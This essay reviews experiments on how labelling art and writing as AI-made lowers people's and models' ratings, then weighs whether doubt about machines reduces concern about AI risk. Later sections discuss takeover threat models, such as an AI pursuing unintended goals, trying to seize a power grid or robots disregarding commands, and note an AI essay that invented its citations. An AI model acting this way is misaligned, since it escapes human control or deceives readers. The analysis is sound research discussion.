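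Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer two main interpretations of the link between how much people like a picture and whether they think a person made it. The first is that people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it. The second is that people treat their own enjoyment as evidence of who made it. They assume that only someone with feelings and intentions can make moving art, so if a picture moves them, they conclude that a person must have made it.

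Some evidence supports the first reading. The link was strongest among people who disliked AI art (24.8 points) and weakest among those who admired it most (16.6 points), as one would expect if it came from valuing human makers. Participants also named their favorite last, so they may have chosen it from the pictures they already considered human. But the same pattern appears in Porter and Machery's experiment, in which people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. With each extra point for quality, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person had written the poem. This fits the second reading better, though readers may have suspected who the author was before rating the poem. Some participants in the picture study also explained that a picture must be human because it had artistic vision, but such explanations were rare.

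People might also want their answers to be consistent, or a picture might seem purposeful, making it both more likable and more human. To separate the two main explanations, Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose an experiment based on research into moods. People in a good mood say they are more satisfied with their lives, but not if someone first points out the reason for their mood. Researchers could, for example, play pleasant music while people look at pictures, and remind half of them that the music may be affecting how they feel. The reminder should weaken the link between enjoying a picture and thinking a person made it if people use enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, but should make little difference if the belief produces the enjoyment.

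The second reading would help explain why people can keep a low opinion of AI art despite seeing so much good AI art. If a woman thinks machines can't make anything beautiful, and takes beauty as a sign of a human maker, she will credit the best AI pictures to people and notice only the bad ones as AI. Her experience will then seem to confirm her opinion, even without pride or bad faith on her part. Among the most hostile participants, 43% of the favorites they believed to be human work were AI-made. The self-confirmation is still a guess, because nobody followed the participants over time. They were also volunteers from one blog's readership, who aren't typical of the public.

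In the laboratory study *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) showed 201 people 40 pictures, half of them made by AI. Participants couldn't reliably tell them apart and liked the AI pictures more than the human ones, yet they gave lower ratings to the pictures they believed were made by AI.

### What happens when the label changes

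In blind tests, people form their own beliefs about who made a work, so it is hard to tell whether those beliefs affect how much they like it or the reverse. Label experiments avoid this problem because researchers tell people whether the maker was a person or a machine. This lets researchers measure the human premium, the extra value people give to a work because they believe a person made it.

In two studies published in 2023, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings randomly labeled as made by a human or by an AI. People rated the paintings with human labels higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. In six experiments with 2,965 participants, Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found that people devalued pictures labeled as AI-made even when they said they couldn't distinguish them from human work. They also found that people judged a picture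 with a human label more creative when they compared it with one labeled as AI-made. So AI art may raise the standing of human artists, at least while people can tell which is which.

The preference for human-made work is less consistent in music. Daniel Shank and colleagues first played excerpts by human composers and found that listeners liked an excerpt less when they guessed that an AI had composed it. When the researchers then labeled pieces as AI-composed, the label lowered ratings of classical music but had no detectable effect on ratings of electronic music. They suspect that electronic music already sounds as if a machine might have made it, which would mean that people want a human composer only where they expect one.

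In Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, the premium for human authorship was smaller than the AI poems' lead in blind ratings. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's reanalysis, readers who saw a poet's name on each poem rated its quality 0.81 points higher, on the same 7-point scale, than readers who saw it credited to an AI. That is a large difference, but among readers who were told nothing about authorship, the AI poems scored 1.12 points higher than the human ones. The 0.81 figure probably also overstates the premium, since "William Shakespeare" carries prestige that "a human" doesn't.

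The largest series of label experiments on writing, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, consisted of 16 experiments run between March 2023 and June 2024, with 27,491 American participants in the final samples. In the first, 1,342 people read a poem by ChatGPT and were told that either ChatGPT or "a poet" had written it. The AI label lowered ratings of creativity by about 0.18 standard deviations, and of quality and enjoyment by about 0.14, effects that psychologists usually consider small. In the later experiments, the supposed human author was "a participant in a prior study", and the penalty for AI generally remained. This helps to answer whether the penalty depends on comparing AI with an expert, a question that Zhang and Gosline's work on advertisements left open because its human label always mentioned one.

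The researchers spent most of the series trying to make the penalty larger or smaller, with little success. It appeared in both poetry and prose, and it was about the same whether readers judged artistry or objective quality. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about humans, but this didn't clearly hold up in the next. Giving the AI a name and a gender increased the penalty once, but not in two further attempts.

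One of the last experiments used five human-written stories that had won competitions run by a writing magazine. Readers who thought an AI had written them rated their appeal 0.393 points lower than readers who thought a person had. When the label said that a person had written the story using AI, the drop was almost the same, at 0.390 points. This is hard to reconcile with the view that readers want to hear from someone with life experience, because a person who uses AI still has it. Perhaps readers assumed that the machine had done most of the work. Or they may see any use of AI as contamination, and object to a little as much as to a lot.

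It is also unclear whether the premium affects what people do. In another experiment in the series, readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read a further sample, and the label had no detectable effect on their choice. Ten cents is much less than a book costs, but the choice did involve money.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same trivial story about a man on a bus in 99 ways, including as a sonnet, as a dream and in Cockney. They took 30 of these versions and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same styles. Then 556 people compared the versions in pairs and chose the one that better matched the intended style.

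Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the researchers switched the labels, presenting GPT-4's version as Queneau's. Swapping the names on identical texts therefore made a difference of 13.7 percentage points, enough to separate a modest preference for the machine's version from a rough tie. Some of this effect may again be respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau.

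### Why the label lowers ratings

The label experiments establish that the maker's identity affects people's judgments, but their results are less consistent about why. Four experiments by Millet and colleagues, with 1,708 participants, give the best support for the specialness account. Labeling artworks as AI-made made them seem less creative and therefore less awe-inspiring, especially to people who think only humans can be creative. These people may have been applying a sincere belief, though, rather than defending it.

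The experiments in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* tested the defensive explanation more directly. Two of them, with about 900 people each, measured identity threat, which didn't account for the lower ratings. In every experiment that measured authenticity, readers found writing with an AI label less authentic, and once the researchers controlled for this, the label had no further detectable effect on ratings. This favors the explanation that people care who made a thing. But "authentic" nearly means "by a real person", so the finding may describe the preference more than explain it. People may also be bad at reporting that they feel threatened.

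In the newer series, 1,526 people judged a story, some after reading an article about AI's impressive emotional capabilities. The article did not reduce the penalty for AI writing, although an earlier check had confirmed that it raised people's opinion of those capabilities. This suggests that doubts about whether machines can understand emotion are not the only reason readers mark AI writing down. Similar evidence did make people more willing to rely on an algorithm's predictions in research by Castelo and colleagues. The two results are compatible if people care about ability when they want good advice and about something else when they read fiction.

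Haverals and Martin found evidence for a simpler mechanism when they gave the same task to 13 AI models. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the labels were switched, a difference of 34.3 percentage points, which is about two and a half times the effect in people. The effect persisted when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the AI author was described as "award-winning". In a second study, 14 models judged stories written by all 14, and they judged a story less favourably when it was labelled as AI-written, whichever model had written it.

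Language models have no pride in humanity to defend. Haverals and Martin think the models absorbed the bias from human writing and from the human preferences that developers use in training. If so, a learned association between "AI-generated" and "not very good" can be enough to make a judge rate a work lower, even if the judge doesn't feel threatened. People have presumably picked up the same association from years of complaints that machine writing is soulless. Pride may still be the original source of the bias, because the people who passed it on may have been defending humanity's status.

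The association also seems to influence the reasons judges give. Haverals and Martin report that the same feature of a text could count as a merit under one label and a fault under the other. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, found something similar with essays. Participants compared two unlabeled arguments, one by a person and one by an AI, and about nine in ten recognized the AI's. Those who rated it higher than the human argument praised its clear reasoning and its evidence, while those who rated it lower said it lacked both. The AI had made up the studies it cited, so the participants who praised its evidence were too generous. The experiment used only two texts, so it is weak evidence about AI writing in general, but it shows that preconceptions can raise people's opinion of a machine's work as well as lower it.

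This makes it risky to take people's explanations at face value. A reader who calls a story flat after learning that ChatGPT wrote it may sincerely believe she is judging the writing. The blind tests suggest that readers often wouldn't notice the flatness if they didn't know ChatGPT wrote the story.

Jefferson may be right that a machine's sonnet has no felt emotion behind it, but most readers of a short poem can't tell. The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study are the main exception. They read unlabeled passages and preferred the human ones. Neither pride nor a learned association with the word "AI" easily explains that preference, although they might have recognized the machine's style and marked it down for that.

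### Novels and lasting reputations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from works that take a few minutes to read, hear or look at, and most of the participants were internet users whom researchers paid a dollar or two. A writer who can produce 450 good words may not be able to keep a novel's characters consistent and its plot interesting for hundreds of pages. Blind tests of whole novels are scarce, partly because few people will read two novels for an experiment.

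The limited evidence involves people working with AI. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, a major Japanese literary award, in January 2024 and then said that about 5% of her short novel came word for word from a chatbot. The admission caused an argument, but she kept the prize. Her case shows that expert judges can approve of a good book containing a small amount of machine text, but not that a machine could write a good book by itself.

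Reputation takes even longer to study. Shakespeare's standing rests on centuries of people rereading and performing him, and an experiment that asks for a rating after one reading can't reproduce that. EMI has the longest record of any machine composer, and some of its music dates from the 1980s. Cope put 5,000 of its chorales in the style of Bach online, and few of them have entered the concert repertoire. He came to think that having so many was part of the problem, because people didn't value any one piece when the program could always produce another. In the mid-2000s he retired EMI and destroyed its databases so that its output would be finite, like a human composer's.

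## Whether doubt about machines lowers concern about AI risk

Campaigners on AI risk think that doubts about machines make people less concerned that very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* argues that people take pride in their intellectual abilities, and that many never wanted to believe an AI might make art, write books or beat them at chess. According to PauseAI, this makes it hard for them to accept that AI could become more intelligent than they are, which is one reason they don't believe in the danger.

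For belief in human specialness to reduce concern about AI risk, it must lower people's estimates of what machines can do, and those low estimates must lower their concern. The evidence for the first step is mixed. People who think only humans can be creative give machine-made art less credit, but chess and Go players soon accepted that machines had beaten them, even when losing hurt.

The second step is partly arithmetic. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems, someone's estimate of the risk should equal the probability that AI surpasses people multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe if it does. Suppose an impressive demonstration raises a woman's estimate that AI will surpass people from 20% to 80%. If she thinks such an AI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, her estimate of the risk rises from 6% to 24%. If she thinks the chance is 1%, it rises from 0.2%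 to 0.8%, and she probably still won't worry. Convincing people that machines are capable therefore raises their concern much only if they already think a more capable machine would be dangerous.

PauseAI also suggests that people see humanity as special regardless of what machines can do, like the main character in a story, with "plot armor" that guarantees a happy ending. If so, they should dismiss every possible cause of extinction, but they don't. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 US adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. They estimate that 42% of the population would choose nuclear war and only 4% AI, the lowest share for any specific threat on the list.

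AI may come so far behind nuclear war because people find nuclear war easier to imagine, since nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities. People may also doubt that a machine could ever be capable enough to wipe us out, a doubt that PauseAI's point about intellectual pride addresses. A general feeling that humanity can't end doesn't explain the gap, and neither do some of PauseAI's other explanations for disbelief, such as that people don't like to think about death or that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong.

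### The argument over "AI denialism"

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the AI company Unanimous AI, makes a similar diagnosis. In Big Think's *The rise of AI denialism*, he wrote that society was entering denial, the first stage of grief, over the possibility that humans will soon lose "cognitive supremacy" to machines. He was responding to people who said in 2025 that AI progress had stalled and that AI's output was "slop". In a later version, VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, he added that denialists often insist that AI will never have creativity or emotional intelligence. He warned that denial will leave people less prepared for the risks.

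Rosenberg is mostly concerned with risks other than extinction. He expects AI to devastate creative jobs, and he worries that AI agents will track people's expressions, voices and breathing to manipulate them. He thinks emotional intelligence, which people tend to see as a human advantage, could be a weakness, since the agent could read our faces while its own smiling face would be designed to win our trust. Doubt could plausibly leave people unprotected here, because someone who is sure that machines can't understand emotions has less reason to be on guard when a sympathetic chatbot tries to sell them something.

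Richard Stevens, a lawyer, replied in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* that Rosenberg's essay doesn't name a single denialist. He also accuses Rosenberg of shifting from "denialism", the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming evidence, to "denial", a way of coping with distress. This makes someone who merely disagrees with Rosenberg about AI appear to have a psychological problem. Stevens calls this poisoning the well, because it turns readers against the critics before they hear the critics' arguments.

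Stevens is right about Rosenberg's essay, but other writers have been more specific. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, complains that a large share of the AI coverage in outlets such as the *New York Times* and NPR is denialist, including articles that dismiss chatbots as incompetent. Naming the outlets lets readers check whether the articles are wrong, but it doesn't show that their writers were protecting themselves from an upsetting truth.

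Rosenberg could have made his factual case without the psychological explanation. Anyone who said in late 2025 that AI progress was over was mistaken, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. But some of the people he criticizes were predicting a financial crash, which can happen while the technology keeps improving. Shares in internet companies collapsed in 2000, for example, but the internet kept growing. Someone can think both that investors are paying too much for AI companies and that AI is dangerous.

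Both men have a stake in the argument. Rosenberg sells AI, and the center that publishes Mind Matters openly promotes belief in "human exceptionalism", which is close to human specialness. These interests don't show that either man is wrong.

Emily Bender, a linguist who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", objects to the diagnosis for another reason. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) writes that critics like her reject the assumptions that AI is a single thing and that its spread is inevitable, which she thinks enthusiasts and "doomers" share. She says these critics are not afraid, badly informed or thinking wishfully. She would rather discuss the devaluing of people's work, the theft of artists' work and the building of enormous data centers. She wants labor and data regulations that "bring these companies to heel".

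Bender partly fits PauseAI's account, since she doubts that the machines are intelligent and doesn't worry about their taking over. But she is still concerned about AI. Someone who dismisses fears of an AI catastrophe may actively oppose other things AI companies do. If PauseAI wants new restrictions on these companies, some of its allies may be people who think the machines are unintelligent.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is very worried about AI risk, uses the word "denial" more carefully than Rosenberg. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares people who dismiss AI risk to people who deny climate change. But he considers "skepticism" a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test such systems yet. He reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks from existing systems. This distinction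 weakens his comparison with climate change, since scientists can measure how much the Earth has already warmed. He also appeals to a consensus within the AI safety community, but many people joined that community because they were worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why a threat to human uniqueness might raise fear

People who want humans to be unique might become more afraid of a machine that seems to threaten this, rather than dismiss it. An experiment with robots supports this. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as only able to follow commands.

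People who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, which psychologists call a realistic threat, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also disliked robots more and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain this opposition statistically, though the realistic threat was often the stronger factor.

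Participants who felt that robots threatened human uniqueness were more inclined to oppose the research, as people would want to do if the danger were real. But a robot that can ignore its orders is alarming even to someone who takes no pride in being human, and the experiment doesn't separate that alarm from wounded pride. Participants were also told what the robots could do, so they had little opportunity to deny it. PauseAI's claim is about an earlier stage, when people decide whether to believe a machine is that capable.

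The two accounts could therefore both be right. Someone might deny a machine's abilities for as long as she can and then become frightened. Lee Sedol's history loosely fits this pattern. He was confident of beating AlphaGo, came to regard it as creative, and now warns against losing control of AI. But he was confident because he had studied AlphaGo's earlier games, not because he refused to consider its abilities, and one Go player's experience doesn't show how most people react.

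Intuitive dualism also predicts fear of robots, according to Berent. In *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times), she argues that a robot vacuum cleaner conflicts with people's intuitions because it is an object that acts on its own. Berent thinks people resolve the conflict by imagining an immaterial mind inside the machine, and that a servant with a mind of its own can rebel. She points out that stories of rebellious artifacts, such as the Jewish legend of the golem, a man made of clay, are much older than computers.

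Berent considered an AI takeover improbable and worried that fear of it distracts people from problems such as the loss of privacy. She therefore used psychology to explain why people believe in the danger, while PauseAI uses it to explain why they don't. Neither explanation is evidence about how dangerous AI is, and Berent acknowledged that hers doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible.

### Whether doubters worry less

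*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners, who research or develop AI, and 212 members of the public in 2025 about both creativity and harm. Of the public, 74% strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. The public was also more worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such doubts made people complacent. Among the public, 83% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 46% of practitioners. Over the long term, such as the next ten years, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect.

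In this survey, the more doubtful group was also more pessimistic. This counts against a simple version of PauseAI's claim, but it isn't decisive because Loakman and Lin didn't ask about extinction. The harm that respondents named most often was to the reliability of information, and a machine doesn't need to be creative to flood the internet with lies. Someone could give AI the lowest possible rating for creativity and expect it to ruin the news, yet dismiss the idea that it might cause human extinction.

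Loakman and Lin also compare groups, not individuals. Within each group, the people who are surest that AI can't create might still be the least worried. The comparison doesn't show that doubt causes worry either, since disliking AI could cause both. In the survey, 90% of the public opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted material without explicit consent, compared with 64% of practitioners. People who think AI companies rob artists have a reason to resent AI, and resentment may make them more willing to call it both uncreative and harmful. Practitioners may want to believe that their work does some good.

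The sample is another weakness. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. But a much larger American survey by the Pew Research Center in 2024 found a similar gap in optimism. According to Loakman and Lin, 56% of AI experts in that survey had a favorable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17% of the public.

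Elsey and Moss estimate from their April 2023 poll that 67% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, while only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Even if everyone in the 22% was also in the 67%, at least 45% of adults held the first view but not the second. Some of them may have thought that both would happen more than 50 years from now. Still, doubt about AI's eventual intelligence can't be the main reason these people weren't concerned, because they didn't have that doubt.

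The differences between groups in the poll only partly fit PauseAI's account. Older adults were much more skeptical than younger ones that AI would surpass people, and they thought extinction less likely, as PauseAI would predict. Yet the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause in some kinds of AI research. Women were also more skeptical than men and more supportive of a pause.

People were more likely to support a pause if they thought extinction more likely, worried more about AI in their daily lives, or expected it to do more harm. Someone afraid of losing her job can therefore want a pause as much as someone afraid of extinction. Overall, 51% supported a pause, although 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all.

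The wording of the questions also affects the answers. A Monmouth University poll found that 41% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 31% in Elsey and Moss's poll a few months later. They suggest that Monmouth's respondents may have imagined something more frightening, because Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". If so, crediting machines with thought raises concern, which supports the second step in PauseAI's argument. But the two polls also offered different answer options, so the description may not explain the difference.

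Many people apparently don't connect how intelligent AI will become with how dangerous it will be. In the Yahoo survey of October 2025, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Android Central reported in its headline about the same survey that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. If more than 50% gave that answer, the two groups must overlap by at least 11% of respondents. Perhaps these people expect AI to destroy us without outsmarting us, for example by starting a war by mistake. Or they may call two incompatible futures "somewhat likely" because they have no idea which will happen.

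### What people say when they dismiss the risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers signed it. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers showed the statement to members of the American public that year and asked whether they agreed and why. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted these people's comments by theme.

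| Theme in the comments | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Only 5% said that AI wasn't intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to be dangerous. Other comments also rated machines poorly, including one from a person who couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. But that person was describing current technology, and many people who said AI wasn't yet a threat accepted that it might become one. Someone convinced that human intelligence differs in kind from anything a machine could have wouldn't usually leave that possibility open.

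In the comments about control, several people wrote that AI would always do what its programmers told it to do, which resembles Lovelace's remark. This is wrong about language models, but pride in humanity need not be the cause. A person could easily make the mistake because it is true of the simple machines she uses every day.

People's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Someone whose pride makes the idea of a machine takeover feel absurd will call it absurd without mentioning pride. In nearly a quarter of the comments, people asserted that AI wouldn't cause extinction, often without much explanation, and pride could explain some of these assertions. It is harder to explain the most common objection this way, which was that climate change or nuclear war is more urgent. People who raised it were comparing AI with other dangers, and some of them still accepted that AI could be a problem.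 The statement itself encouraged this comparison by mentioning pandemics and nuclear war.

The comments are also three years old. Someone who cited Siri's failures in 2023 might answer differently after using a current language model, while someone who objected because of climate change might not. Asking the same people again would help show whose answers depended on how capable they thought machines were.

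Campaigners have proposed many psychological explanations for why people dismiss AI risk that don't involve human specialness. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* illustrates several with invented characters. A manager avoids thinking about AI's dangers because he hopes it will make him rich. A young researcher skips her slides about extinction because she is afraid of looking foolish in front of confident colleagues. A software developer dismisses the warnings because he dislikes the people who give them. These stories are believable, but they are not data, and the post acknowledges that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk.

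Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, took years to accept the warnings about it. PauseAI quotes him as saying that it is very hard for your ego to accept that what you have worked on for decades might be very dangerous to humanity. This kind of pride in one's own work can raise estimates of machines' abilities rather than lower them. A researcher who is proud of her system will tend to think highly of its abilities while resisting the idea that it could hurt anyone.

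### Whether a dangerous machine needs a humanlike mind

A few of the people who disagreed with the statement said that AI couldn't be dangerous because it has no consciousness, or that it had no reason to take over because it feels no emotion. They combined the claim that machines only imitate with low concern about AI risk. Even if AI lacks consciousness and emotion, that may not make it safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, argue that even if engineers could never reproduce some feature of human thought, a machine might get the same results by other means. Deep Blue, for example, found winning chess moves without thinking as Kasparov did. In *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that what matters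 is whether machines become able "to predict and steer the world", where steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome.

A machine wouldn't need consciousness to do harm. A chess engine beats its opponent by predicting the best replies and steering the game toward checkmate, without hating the opponent or wanting the prize money. If someone asked Searle's Chinese Room how to break into a bank's computers, good instructions would work whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese. Consciousness could still matter to how we ought to treat a machine.

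If the risk from AI depends on what machines can do, much of the argument over human specialness has no bearing on it. Jefferson could be right that no machine will feel grief, and Searle could be right that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and AI might still be able to take control from people. Doubts about what machines can do are relevant to the risk only when they concern abilities that a takeover would require. The quality of a machine's poems doesn't matter here, except that someone who is unimpressed by them may underestimate its ability to plan or persuade.

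Yudkowsky and Soares's case that AI will be catastrophic depends on more than the claim that humans have no special spark. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and that this process will tend to make the systems very capable. They also argue that training AI to be more capable will tend to make it more driven to achieve difficult goals, which probably won't be the ones its developers intended. Each of these claims is controversial. Someone who thinks engineers will learn to choose an AI's goals reliably can agree that humans have no special spark and still reject the conclusion.

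Skeptics can also reply that steering the world takes abilities machines don't have. In her 2020 op-ed, Berent cited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argued that AI lacked common sense. When someone asked Siri for restaurants that weren't McDonald's, it listed the local McDonald's. Berent added that if a Tesla can't reliably avoid an unfamiliar obstacle, it is hard to see how the car would take the initiative to hijack itself.

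The Siri example is out of date. Language models now handle such requests easily, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical person. But the world is much harder to steer than a game. A chess engine has all the rules and can try out millions of moves without consequences. An AI trying to take over a country's power grid would have incomplete information and could make mistakes that gave it away, and people could disconnect it. One of the main disagreements between skeptics and campaigners is how much intelligence would help with these problems.

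The flaw that researchers found in KataGo gives the skeptics some support, because a superhuman AI might also have weaknesses that would let people stop it. But KataGo did not adapt to the researchers' attacks, so they could keep trying until they found the flaw. People might not get as many attempts against an AI that was trying to take control.

### Why some people expect powerful AI and still dismiss the danger

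Experts can disagree about AI risk while agreeing about what machines will be able to do. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 11 people who were worried about AI risk and 11 who were skeptical of it. The skeptics included many people with excellent records of predicting world events. By the end of the study, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the skeptics' was 0.12%. Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically important intellectual work by 2100.

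Doubt about machines' abilities can't by itself explain the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%, because they weren't almost certain that AI would never surpass people. To reach that estimate, someone who gave such AI even a 50% chance of arriving would have to think it had only about a 0.24% chance of then causing a catastrophe (0.5 × 0.0024 = 0.0012). The groups disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do and how well people would respond to it. Twenty-two people are too few to represent all experts, but these skeptics show that someone can expect machines to surpass humans and still consider the danger tiny.

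Other people give AI risk low priority because they think the warnings do harm. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) argues that apocalyptic predictions could stifle efforts to regulate problems that already exist. Its examples include legal systems that disproportionately punish people of color and hiring software that gives lower ratings to résumés with feminine-coded terms. Someone can make this argument and still expect machines to become highly capable. The argument is weaker against measures that would address both existing and predicted problems, such as requiring companies to let outsiders inspect their systems.

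Some people dismiss warnings about AI because they distrust those who give them. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* says that big AI companies sometimes call AI dangerous to block the free distribution of open-source projects that compete with their products. PauseAI replies that many of the scientists who warn about AI have nothing to gain, and that the companies themselves said almost nothing about the danger until May 2023. If a company would profit from rules that keep out its competitors, people should give its warnings little weight, but they still have to consider the arguments of people who wouldn't profit.

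Yampolskiy's classification of objections to AI risk lists more than 30, and most of them don't require believing that humans are superior. People say, for example, that superhuman AI is too far off, that we could always switch it off, or that it would be benevolent, which assumes a machine better than us. The list also includes "Heads in the Sand", which has the same name as the objection Turing mocked.

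### A study that would test the whole argument

None of these studies measures how belief in human specialness affects people's estimates of machines' abilities and, in turn, their concern about AI risk. Złotowski and colleagues varied how autonomous the robots seemed, but not how special people thought humans were. Loakman and Lin measured doubts about creativity and opinions about harm to society, while Elsey and Moss measured expectations about intelligence and extinction. Rethink Priorities recorded reasons but did not measure pride.

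A better study could begin by asking people how special they think humans are, without mentioning AI. A few weeks later, the researchers would reassure a randomly chosen half of them about humanity's worth. Seth Baum, a risk researcher quoted by Yampolskiy, suggests that people with a firmer sense of self-worth are more receptive to information that would otherwise threaten it, and that superintelligence could be an especially strong threat. Both groups would then predict how well a particular AI system had done on a set of tasks. Because the researchers would already know the results, they could tell whether a low prediction underestimated the system.

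Next, the researchers would tell a random half of the participants the real results, then ask everyone how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by a certain date and which restrictions they would support. If PauseAI is right, the reassured people should make higher and more accurate predictions and be more concerned about AI risk. Learning the real results should also raise concern, especially among people who had underestimated the machine. If threats to human uniqueness mainly cause fear, reassurance should instead lower concern, particularly among people who care most about being special.

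The study would need to be large, because an effect that passes through two steps can be very small. Suppose reassurance raises people's estimates of the machine by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of increase raises concern by 0.3. Reassurance would then raise concern by only 0.06 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.3). To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, the researchers would need about 8,800 people, with 4,400 in each half. With as many participants as Elsey and Moss had, they would miss it about two times in three.
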